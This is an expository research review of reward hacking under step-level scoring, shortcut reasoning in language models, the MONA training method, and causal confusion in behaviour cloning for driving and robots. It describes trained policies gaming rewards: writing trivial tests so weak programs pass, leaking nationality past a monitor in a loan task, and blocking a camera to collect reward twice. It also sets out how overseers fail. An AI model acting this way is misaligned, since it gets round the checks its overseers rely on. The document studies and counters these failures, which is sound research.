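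The cancellation may protect a training run less well, because it holds for a whole solution, while training often credits a step only with the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose the policy has written its three planning steps, each scored 0.7, and can finish with three correct steps that the scorer rates 0. Subtracting the full solution's average of 0.35 gives each of the last three steps −0.35. Even with a reward of 1 for the right answer, finishing is worth −0.05, while stopping is worth 0. This can happen because the average depends on what the policy writes later, which the 2024 guarantee did not allow. Crediting every step with the total for the whole solution avoids the problem, but the step scores then cancel completely and have no effect on what the policy learns.

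### Outside mathematics

All of these repairs need at least some problems with checkable answers, and the four from 2026 use the answer check throughout training. Other tasks can supply an outcome reward instead. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that edit video with software tools and receive a step reward from a judge for each turn, plus an outcome reward for the result. After the 30th update, the step reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

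Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone. The gain is small, and the researchers chose the schedule after seeing when the problem began.

A model can also learn very little from an accurate answer check. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The model had to name the features of the request that determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered and score every explanation correctly.

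The model scored 0.731 before this training. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs. When the reward checked only the decision, almost every explanation passed from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Its true score fell to 0.714.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a reward that checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. The model learned to list extra features, in one case eight when three were enough. Its measured reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. The true score also ended lower than with exact training in all ten repeat runs, which varied the model and the training set-up, though by widely differing amounts.

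## Training on approval of each step to prevent longer schemes

Rewarding only the final result would stop policies from exploiting step scores, which they do in many ways, but it can also reward a model for reaching a right answer by a method that does not establish it. Wang and colleagues showed that models can do this by planting the answer in the prompt. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in finished models working on science problems, without planting any answers.

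They looked for solutions in which the model guesses, searches or asserts something at the step the problem is meant to test. In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt from several facts, including that the salt is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage fitted, and stopped. It never calculated that thallium carbonate would be 87% metal and thallium nitrate 77%, which rules them out.

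Some of Ren and colleagues' other cases are debatable. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer.

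To measure how common shortcuts are, specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labels to tune a panel of three language models, none of which judged its own solutions. The panel agreed with the specialists on 75% of the other 120 solutions. It then judged 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. For comparison, it also judged 603 solutions to easy problems.

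| Problems | Shortcuts, all models | Shortcuts, strongest version of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Contest | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the contest and exam problems, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. All the rates are rough, since the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the specialists found and objected to 17% of the solutions that the specialists passed.

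Ren and colleagues suspect that training causes the shortcuts. If a model gets a reward whenever its final answer matches the known one, guessing and checking always earns more reward than giving up. They call this a conjecture and ran no training experiment to test it. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts, which is some evidence against the conjecture if the newer versions had more training of this kind. Uesato and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about training, because training on outcomes led to more bad reasoning than training by imitation.

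Looking for mistakes in each step would miss some of these shortcuts, because a lucky guess followed by a correct check contains no mistake. Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker, which passed 14.7% of the right answers reached by shortcuts and found small slips in 53% of those reached properly. A better judge would have to assess whether each step was a sensible way to proceed.

### Trusting a result because of the steps

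People often trust a result because they understand the process that produced it. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought, a research organisation, was building an AI research assistant on the same principle.

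Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. The assistant can search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or judge each step without learning whether the supplements worked.

One advantage is that designers can use such a system where they have no outcomes to train on, as with forecasts that reach decades ahead. Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that it is safer. A designer who rewards outcomes has to measure them, and a capable system may find it easier to interfere with the measurement than to do the job, for example by tampering with a sensor or corrupting the institution that reports the figures. If the designer instead chooses each part of the system because there is good reason to think it will do its own job well, the system has no overall score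 to inflate.

They admit that designers have a strong incentive to do the opposite, because training all of a system's parts together on any one measure nearly always improves its performance on that measure. The parts then no longer have separate jobs that a person can understand. By 2022, this had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

Stuhlmüller and Byun credit most of these ideas to Christiano and Uesato. In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer to rate highest after thinking about it for a long time. In chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer considers good, even if better ones exist. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm with this approach. Careless ratings should produce a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might hide the problem from anyone who could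 correct it.

### Keeping later rewards out of earlier steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", change what each step receives credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step *i* to raise

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

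In MONA, training adjusts it to raise only

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task. Training gives no weight to rewards from later steps, as if $\gamma$ were 0, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Most methods for training on a process reward model also credit each step for the scores of later steps. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this undoes much of the benefit, because the policy learns steps that look good to the overseer and also lead to a high reward later in ways the overseer has failed to notice.

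In their first experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Another model rates the tests for correctness. The program's reward depends on how many of the tests it passes, and it has ten times the weight of the rating. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the program then passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all.

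| | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary credit for writing the tests | MONA credit for writing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it is easy to write a program that passes them. MONA does not count the program's reward when scoring the tests, so thorough tests score slightly higher than trivial ones. The overseer can prevent the scheme without recognising it, as long as it rates the scheme's first step slightly below an honest one.

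Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general result, using a diagram with arrows from each thing to what it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward credited to that action. In ordinary training, these paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they stop at the current step, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later cheat. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

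The result holds only if the overseer judges each step without seeing where it led. It therefore doesn't cover process reward models whose builders estimate step labels by sampling continuations from the step and checking how they end.

### Three test environments

In each environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards and varied only how far later rewards flowed back.

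For the test-writing task, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash and simple Python problems, with ten runs of each method. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It might check a counting program only on an empty list, for which the right answer is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests it never saw. The model could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what it tried during training.

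In the second task, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model scored almost perfectly after ordinary training, which meant that information about nationality was getting past the monitor. With MONA it scored about 70%, close to the best possible without that information.

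The third environment is a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 on every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should collect the reward only once. But there are two boxes, and the agent can use one to block the camera and then push both into the hole. If delivering one box honestly takes 10 steps and the scheme takes 25, the agent earns 0.9 for the honest delivery and 1.75 for the scheme.

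Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results from DeepMind's released data for a neural network trained on this task. After ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes and never cheated.

However, the MONA agent achieved its near-perfect score with an overseer that knew the answer. Its approval was based on the value of each position to a policy that already did the task honestly. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent had to plan over more steps to complete the task at all, which made it more likely to find the cheat. Even with large errors, some intermediate planning length gave good results without cheating, but a designer who could not detect the cheat would have trouble finding that length.

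In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could profit by taking turns winning at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried this collusion but never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### What the overseer has to get right

MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests but does not by itself create an incentive to write good ones. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are correct. If the rater judged only correctness, trivial tests would be rated as highly as good ones, and the model would have no reason to avoid them, since they are easier to write. Lindner replied that the model would then keep its initial habits, which did not include writing trivial tests. The rater also seems to have given fuller tests higher ratings, although its instructions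 mentioned only correctness. The team did not try a reward for correctness alone, so it is unknown how much the result depends on those higher ratings.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the policy earned a perfect score with one opening sentence and needed no later step to benefit from it. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues reply that an overseer can detect a cheat in one step more easily than a scheme spread over many, and that designers can choose steps small enough to judge. That seems reasonable for a program of twenty lines, but in some tasks one email or one payment could do a lot of damage.

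The most serious difficulty is how the overseer should judge usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should usually predict how much a step will help, assuming that the agent carries on with the task. They arrange the alternatives by how much each depends on real outcomes. At one end, the overseer approves only steps that would help if the overseer finished the task instead of the agent, which is safe but restrictive. At the other, the overseer lets the agent finish and uses the resulting reward as the approval, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

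Intermediate options can fail without the designer noticing. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The cheating came back, because applications that hinted at nationality led the copy to better decisions and so earned more approval. A prediction market could fail the same way. Traders who noticed the hints would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the rewritten application without knowing why the forecast was high.

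Filan describes an overseer with moderate foresight as the dangerous case. Suppose an agent proposes an unusual company structure that will make large profits through fraud. An overseer who cannot foresee the profits has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees the fraud will refuse. But an overseer who foresees the profits and not the fraud may approve. Lindner thought this partial foresight unlikely when a person works through the consequences, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

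In practice, a designer would probably train a model to give the approval, as with process reward models. Heath tried this on the camera task. Two small models learned from sampled steps to estimate the chances that an attempt would end honestly and that it would end in cheating, and the difference between these estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiment. An agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe. A longer run would be more informative, especially because the estimates were based on how attempts ended, and approval of that kind allowed cheating to return in the loan task.

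### The price of an overseer who must understand

MONA discourages good plans as well as bad ones when the overseer cannot follow them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who did not see its point would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

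The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer is an expert with policy $\pi$, and that approval equals the return $V_\pi(s')$ that the expert would earn by taking over from the next state $s'$. Leaving out discounting, the agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[V_\pi(s')].$$

The agent can always choose the action the expert would take, so its choice is at least as good as the expert's if the expert takes every later step. By a standard theorem in reinforcement learning, an agent that chooses this way at every step earns at least as much as the expert overall. If the approval instead reflects the best possible policy, the agent learns that policy. Both results assume that the overseer can estimate these returns accurately, which is hard on an unfamiliar task.

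Experiments could test how far an agent can surpass its overseer. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how much better than the amateur the program becomes. He also doubted that move 37 was such a hard case, since commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Lindner agreed that people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had, and gave research proposals as an example.

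Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, expects the drawback to be far greater. He was criticising an earlier version of the idea, which Holden Karnofsky had explained to him. In that version, the AI thinks privately and proposes a step, and its only training signal comes from occasional audits of these proposals before anyone carries them out. According to a later note on his essay, this idea is now also called MONA.

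Byrnes imagines that an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers the steel for its bolts. This may be the right thing to do, but an auditor could know that only by following the whole design so far. The AI is trained only to make its next proposal look good, so nothing but the audit steers it towards useful proposals. The auditor must therefore distinguish the email that would advance the project from thousands of others that sound just as sensible. In the worst case, the auditor would have to redo much of the work.

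The same problem affects requests for information. An AI might propose buying a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can judge whether an AI in that position might plausibly need this information, but not whether the AI really is unsure. Byrnes concludes that an AI trained this way may not accomplish anything significant.

Some mistakes by the overseer would do less harm than this suggests. A reply in the discussion under Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, they can approve going back at the next step, so the agent is slow but still useful. The reply also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This works for booking a table because the overseer knows what a finished booking looks like and can see when the agent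 is no longer heading towards one, but the aeroplane auditor would not know that a wrong email had been sent.

Byrnes accepts that the method solves the problem it is meant for. Without it, an AI might gain a little money or influence that it should not have, do better at its task because of this, and have the behaviour reinforced until nobody could control the AI. He still worries that the AI may develop preferences about the future, because predicting an audit requires it to anticipate the future that the auditor is imagining. These preferences would help it in ordinary audits, so training would strengthen them, and they might lead it to do something harmful in a situation that training never covered. Farquhar and colleagues concede that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent might also happen to take the first step of a scheme because that step looks good in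 its own right.

Byrnes warns that his argument assumes a particular design for future AI, closer to how he thinks the brain learns, and may not apply to language models. The experiments with MONA do not settle the disagreement about how serious the method's drawbacks are, because both language-model tasks had only two steps and a rater could judge the first step without any history. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended closer monitoring, rather than MONA, for the systems of the time. They proposed MONA mainly for later systems whose plans people could no longer check.

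## Driving systems that repeat the last action

Behaviour cloning needs no reward or overseer, but a cloned policy can become very good at predicting a driver's actions without learning to drive.

Suppose a designer records 1,000 frames of a person driving through a town and notes whether the driver is pressing the accelerator or the brake in each one. Drivers rarely change pedals, so in 990 of the frames the action is the same as in the frame before. A policy that always repeats the previous action is therefore 99% accurate. But if it starts at a red light with the brake on, it will keep braking indefinitely, even after the light turns green.

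The policy doesn't need a record of the pedals to do this, since it can infer the previous action from two successive camera frames or a speedometer reading. Copying can even get a lower loss in behaviour cloning than watching the lights. A policy that gives a probability of 0.99 to repeating the last action has an average loss of about 0.056. A policy that watches the road and gives the right action a probability of 0.94 in every frame, including the ten where the driver changes pedals, has a loss of about 0.062. Testing on other recordings would not expose the problem, because copying predicts those just as well.

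In the recordings, the previous action was the driver's and was nearly always still right. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so one wrong action leads to the same wrong action again.

### More information, worse driving

This failure is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. If the designer covers the dashboard, the policy has to use the road instead, and drives better.

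They tested the idea on Mountain Car, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games, all standard tasks. One group of policies received the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number printed on the screen. The other group used the same networks and demonstrations without that input. Both groups predicted the actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted more accurately than the one that didn't, but played worse. As the number of demonstrations increased, the policies without the extra input approached the demonstrator's reward, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did.

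De Haan and colleagues had added the clue themselves in these tests. They cite a more natural case from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions. The record improved predictions of unseen driving, lowering perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 0.989 to 0.834. But the policy with the record drove little more than half as far as the one without it and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although these counts varied widely.

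As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then trying different subsets in the environment and keeping the one that earns the most reward. On Mountain Car and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the misleading input. The method works because the trials provide the information about outcomes that behaviour cloning leaves out.

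### Cars that stop and do not restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a case of this failure that the researchers had not set up deliberately. Their policies drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and received a camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn right". A stationary car in the training data nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the policies came to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some stopped and never set off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so bad human driving did not cause the problem.

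One study trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and measured the share of episodes that failed because the car had stood still for at least the last eight seconds. This share rose with the amount of training data, and most of the best overall results came from only 10 hours. More driving of the same kind doesn't make copying a worse strategy. If repeating the last action is 99% accurate on 1,000 recorded frames, it would still be 99% accurate on 100,000.

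To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to pick up visual cues such as open road or a traffic light. Some cars still failed to restart, but in a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to only 56% in moderate traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

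### A test for copying

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, measure copying without having to watch for stuck cars. They train a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If the network predicts the cloned policy's actions better than the demonstrator's, the policy is probably relying too much on what it just did.

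They applied the test to six simulated bodies, including Hopper and a humanoid. They hid all velocities, so the policy had to compare two successive frames to work out how the body was moving. In all six cases the clone was more predictable than the demonstrator. The humanoid clone's prediction error was about a fortieth of the demonstrator's, and the Hopper clone's was about an eighth. More predictable clones tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward. Some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

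Removing the earlier frame prevents copying, but in these tasks it also removed information the policy needed, and average reward fell in five of the six. Wen and colleagues add a second network that is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, while the policy is trained to prevent this. They also give the second network the correct next action, so that training removes only the information about the past that doesn't bear on what to do next. Together with a limit on how much information the summary can hold, this raised Hopper's reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. The humanoid's reward rose only from 565 to 671, compared with its demonstrator's 4,963.

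On Hopper, the version without the information limit had more than ten times the prediction error of ordinary cloning on unseen demonstrations, yet earned more than twice the reward. A designer who chose between them by prediction error would have picked the worse one. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet for policies that work from camera images, which is an important gap for driving.

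### Errors that accumulate

A policy that never copies its last action can still go wrong through small errors that carry it into situations the demonstrator never met. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ on each step and, in the worst case, never recovers. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is at most $t\epsilon$. If every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1, the expected cost over *T* steps is at most

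$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\epsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon \le T^2\epsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this bound and point out that on some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the length. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100, whereas it would be 1 if each mistake affected only one step. Since 100 is also the cost of failing on every step, the bound guarantees nothing here. The actual expected cost in this worst case is about 37. The squared growth is easier to see over shorter tasks, where the cost rises from 0.5 for 10 steps to 2.0 for 20.

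One remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The designer trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it run. For each situation the policy reaches, the demonstrator records the action they would have taken. The designer adds these examples to the original data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the process.

Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. For example, if a mistake takes at most three steps to correct, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the total cost. The bound grows linearly with *T* only if recovery is possible. For a car that has gone off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

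Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Extra laps by a human player did not help ordinary cloning, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 frames each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from further back. DAgger collected labels for the position right next to the obstacle, and the policy learned to get free.

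The same labels make copying the last action less accurate. Suppose the policy in the first example sits at a green light for 200 frames and the driver labels each one "accelerate". Copying is now right in only 990 of 1,200 frames, or 82.5%, and further rounds of waiting would lower that percentage again.

But someone has to supply the labels, and twenty rounds of the Mario experiment required 100,000 of them. This was practical only because the demonstrator was a program. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of labels on Mountain Car and tens of thousands on Hopper to match their own method. The designer also has to let a poor policy act, which on a real road means sending a car into the situations where it is most likely to crash and asking a driver what they would do there.

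### When actions are numbers

The quadratic bound assumes that the policy usually takes exactly the demonstrator's action. This is reasonable for a choice between two pedals or between words. For such choices, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites later work by Foster and colleagues showing that the usual loss for text can remove the penalty for length entirely. But a policy almost never matches a steering angle exactly, so almost every step counts as a mistake and the bound becomes useless.

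Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, on some tasks in this setting, a policy's error when it acts exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This can happen even if the demonstrator acts smoothly and disturbances die away without correction. For example, a 1-millimetre deviation that grew by 5% per step would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

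The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The corrections that the demonstrator uses to keep either system stable would destabilise the other. A policy could stay safe in both by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the demonstrator. In a simulation built on this idea, cloned policies ended up further off course than a policy that did nothing or one that acted at random.

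This worst-case result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that two techniques already popular in robotics reduced the error in their simulation. One is the diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in stages. The other is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before using a new observation.

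### Robots that act without looking

Some robots carry out actions for up to a second at a time without new observations, which is called open-loop execution. The usual explanation for its success is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to accumulate. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that it helps mainly because human demonstrators act on memories that the robot doesn't have.

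Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for 16 frames before grasping an object. A robot that receives only the latest two frames gets the same still picture throughout the pause. In 15 of the 16 frames the right prediction is to stay still, so the robot may never move. This failure looks just like that of the car at the light, but the robot lacks the information to act correctly, which the car has. If the robot commits to a long enough sequence of actions, it can get through the pause.

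Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks. They gave each policy two frames of history and varied how many actions it carried out before its next observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With demonstrations from programs that used only information available to the policy, a new observation after every action worked best. On a furniture-assembly task, they then added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program's behaviour, and long runs of actions without a new observation became useful again.

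Accumulating error mattered too, but less. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the simpler program did best when it carried out four actions at a time, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues also tried a form of DAgger in which an expert takes over from the point where an attempt starts to go wrong. Three rounds of 40 corrections fixed missed insertions and similar slips, but did not stop the robot from idling or repeatedly aligning a table leg, because the corrections depended on a history that the policy had no access to.

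Giving the policy more history worked better. The table shows how often real two-armed robots succeeded at tipping a single pill out of a bottle and at sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag.

| Frames of history | Actions before looking again | Pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the best long-history policy beat the best short-history one by only three successes on the first task and one on the second. The reversal within each pair of rows is more convincing than these small margins, and it agrees with the simulations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) also matched the performance of action chunking without using it, both in simulation and on real robots.

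### Whether long histories bring copying back

Giving the earlier policies more history made them copy their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) checked whether it still does by running a version of Wen and colleagues' test on three simulated manipulation tasks. For older policies, which predict a single best action, the next action was still more predictable from the last one than it was for the demonstrators. For diffusion policies it was much less predictable than for the demonstrators, which means they used too little of what they had just done.

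The remedy is therefore nearly the reverse of the one from 2020, in which Wen and colleagues made the policy discard information about its previous action. Torne and colleagues instead train the policy to reproduce its past actions along with the future ones. Across their tasks, this and a more efficient way of training tripled the success rate of long-history diffusion policies. Predicting past actions may not explain all of the improvement. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found that it did not always make long histories work, and that freezing the image-processing part of the network also contributed.

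Repeating the last action is no longer the usual failure of the best policies for robot arms, though some still replay a whole demonstrated task. This is partly because designers often don't give policies a history to copy from. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *BPP* that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding history so often makes them worse. They also warn that past actions are not the only misleading patterns in long histories. Zeng and colleagues' real robots did worse with 12 frames than with 8 when they took a new observation after every two actions.

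### Current driving models

The failure also occurs in driving systems, in a less extreme form. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and produces movements. The model also receives the car's recent motion. It writes out its reasoning, then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

In the CARLA simulator, 58.1% of a driving model's plans ran into a stationary obstacle placed 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane. The model had registered the obstacle, since a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images. But on 120 clips of real driving, removing the record of the car's motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. On another 120 clips of unusual events, such as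 roadworks, the ratio was about twelve.

The written reasoning had even less influence on the plan. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

Removing an input that the model always had in training may exaggerate that input's importance, but the collision results don't depend on this comparison. In simulations rebuilt from real drives, the model could replan repeatedly as it approached a stopped car. In 24 scenes where it had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal driving, and still hit the car in 13. The model does brake, so it isn't simply repeating its last action, but it stays too close to its earlier speed for too long.

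Cercola and colleagues corrected this without retraining by nudging the plan away from the obstacle's known position while the model generated it. This reduced the share of plans that hit the obstacle in CARLA from 58.1% to 14.5% and eliminated all collisions in the 24 braking scenes. The model could therefore produce a safe stop, but what it detected had too little effect on its plan. At new sites, a small add-on that estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own representation reduced the collision rate from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% when the exact position was known.

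Ordinary recordings hide the problem because human drivers seldom get into the situations that would reveal it. Those situations are therefore rare in test data as well as training data. On real clips with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the model's plans hit the object, mostly because the objects were parked at the kerb and the car didn't need to brake. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where human drivers looked to steer a policy's attention, instead evaluates the policy on ten simulated driving tasks picked for their risk of causal confusion.

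Those ten tasks come from Bench2Drive, the leading benchmark that lets a driving model control a simulated car. Its comfort score favours cars that don't restart after stopping. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that across eight models, this score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. They propose measuring comfort by distance travelled instead, which reduces the correlation to 0.06.

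## Robots that repeat a demonstrated task when the request changes

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to put a bowl on a cabinet. When asked to put a plate there instead, the arm could still grasp the bowl cleanly and set it on the cabinet, which would have looked like a success to anyone who didn't know the request.

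### How these robots learn, and what LIBERO tests

The arm ran on $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model. Builders of such models usually start with a network that already relates pictures to text, train it on recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they care about. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for OpenVLA, which learned from more than 970,000 recordings before any fine-tuning. At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how to turn it, and one for the gripper. Its builders divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary. The model then learned to predict the demonstrator's movements as if they were text.

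$\pi_{0.5}$ instead generates a short run of movements by a method called flow matching. During training, the demonstrated movement $a$ is mixed with random noise $a_0$,

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a,$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict $a - a_0$, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in a few steps. Both methods are forms of behaviour cloning, so neither loss depends on whether the task succeeded.

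LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 130 household tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Researchers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks. In Spatial, the robot must pick up a black bowl described by its position. In Object, it must put a named grocery item in a basket. Goal has different tasks in a single scene, and Long has tasks with several stages. The robot typically attempts each task 50 times, and the simulator checks whether everything ended up in the right place. The best models have little room to improve on this test. *STVLA* (2026) reports an average of 97.8% for its own model and 96.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

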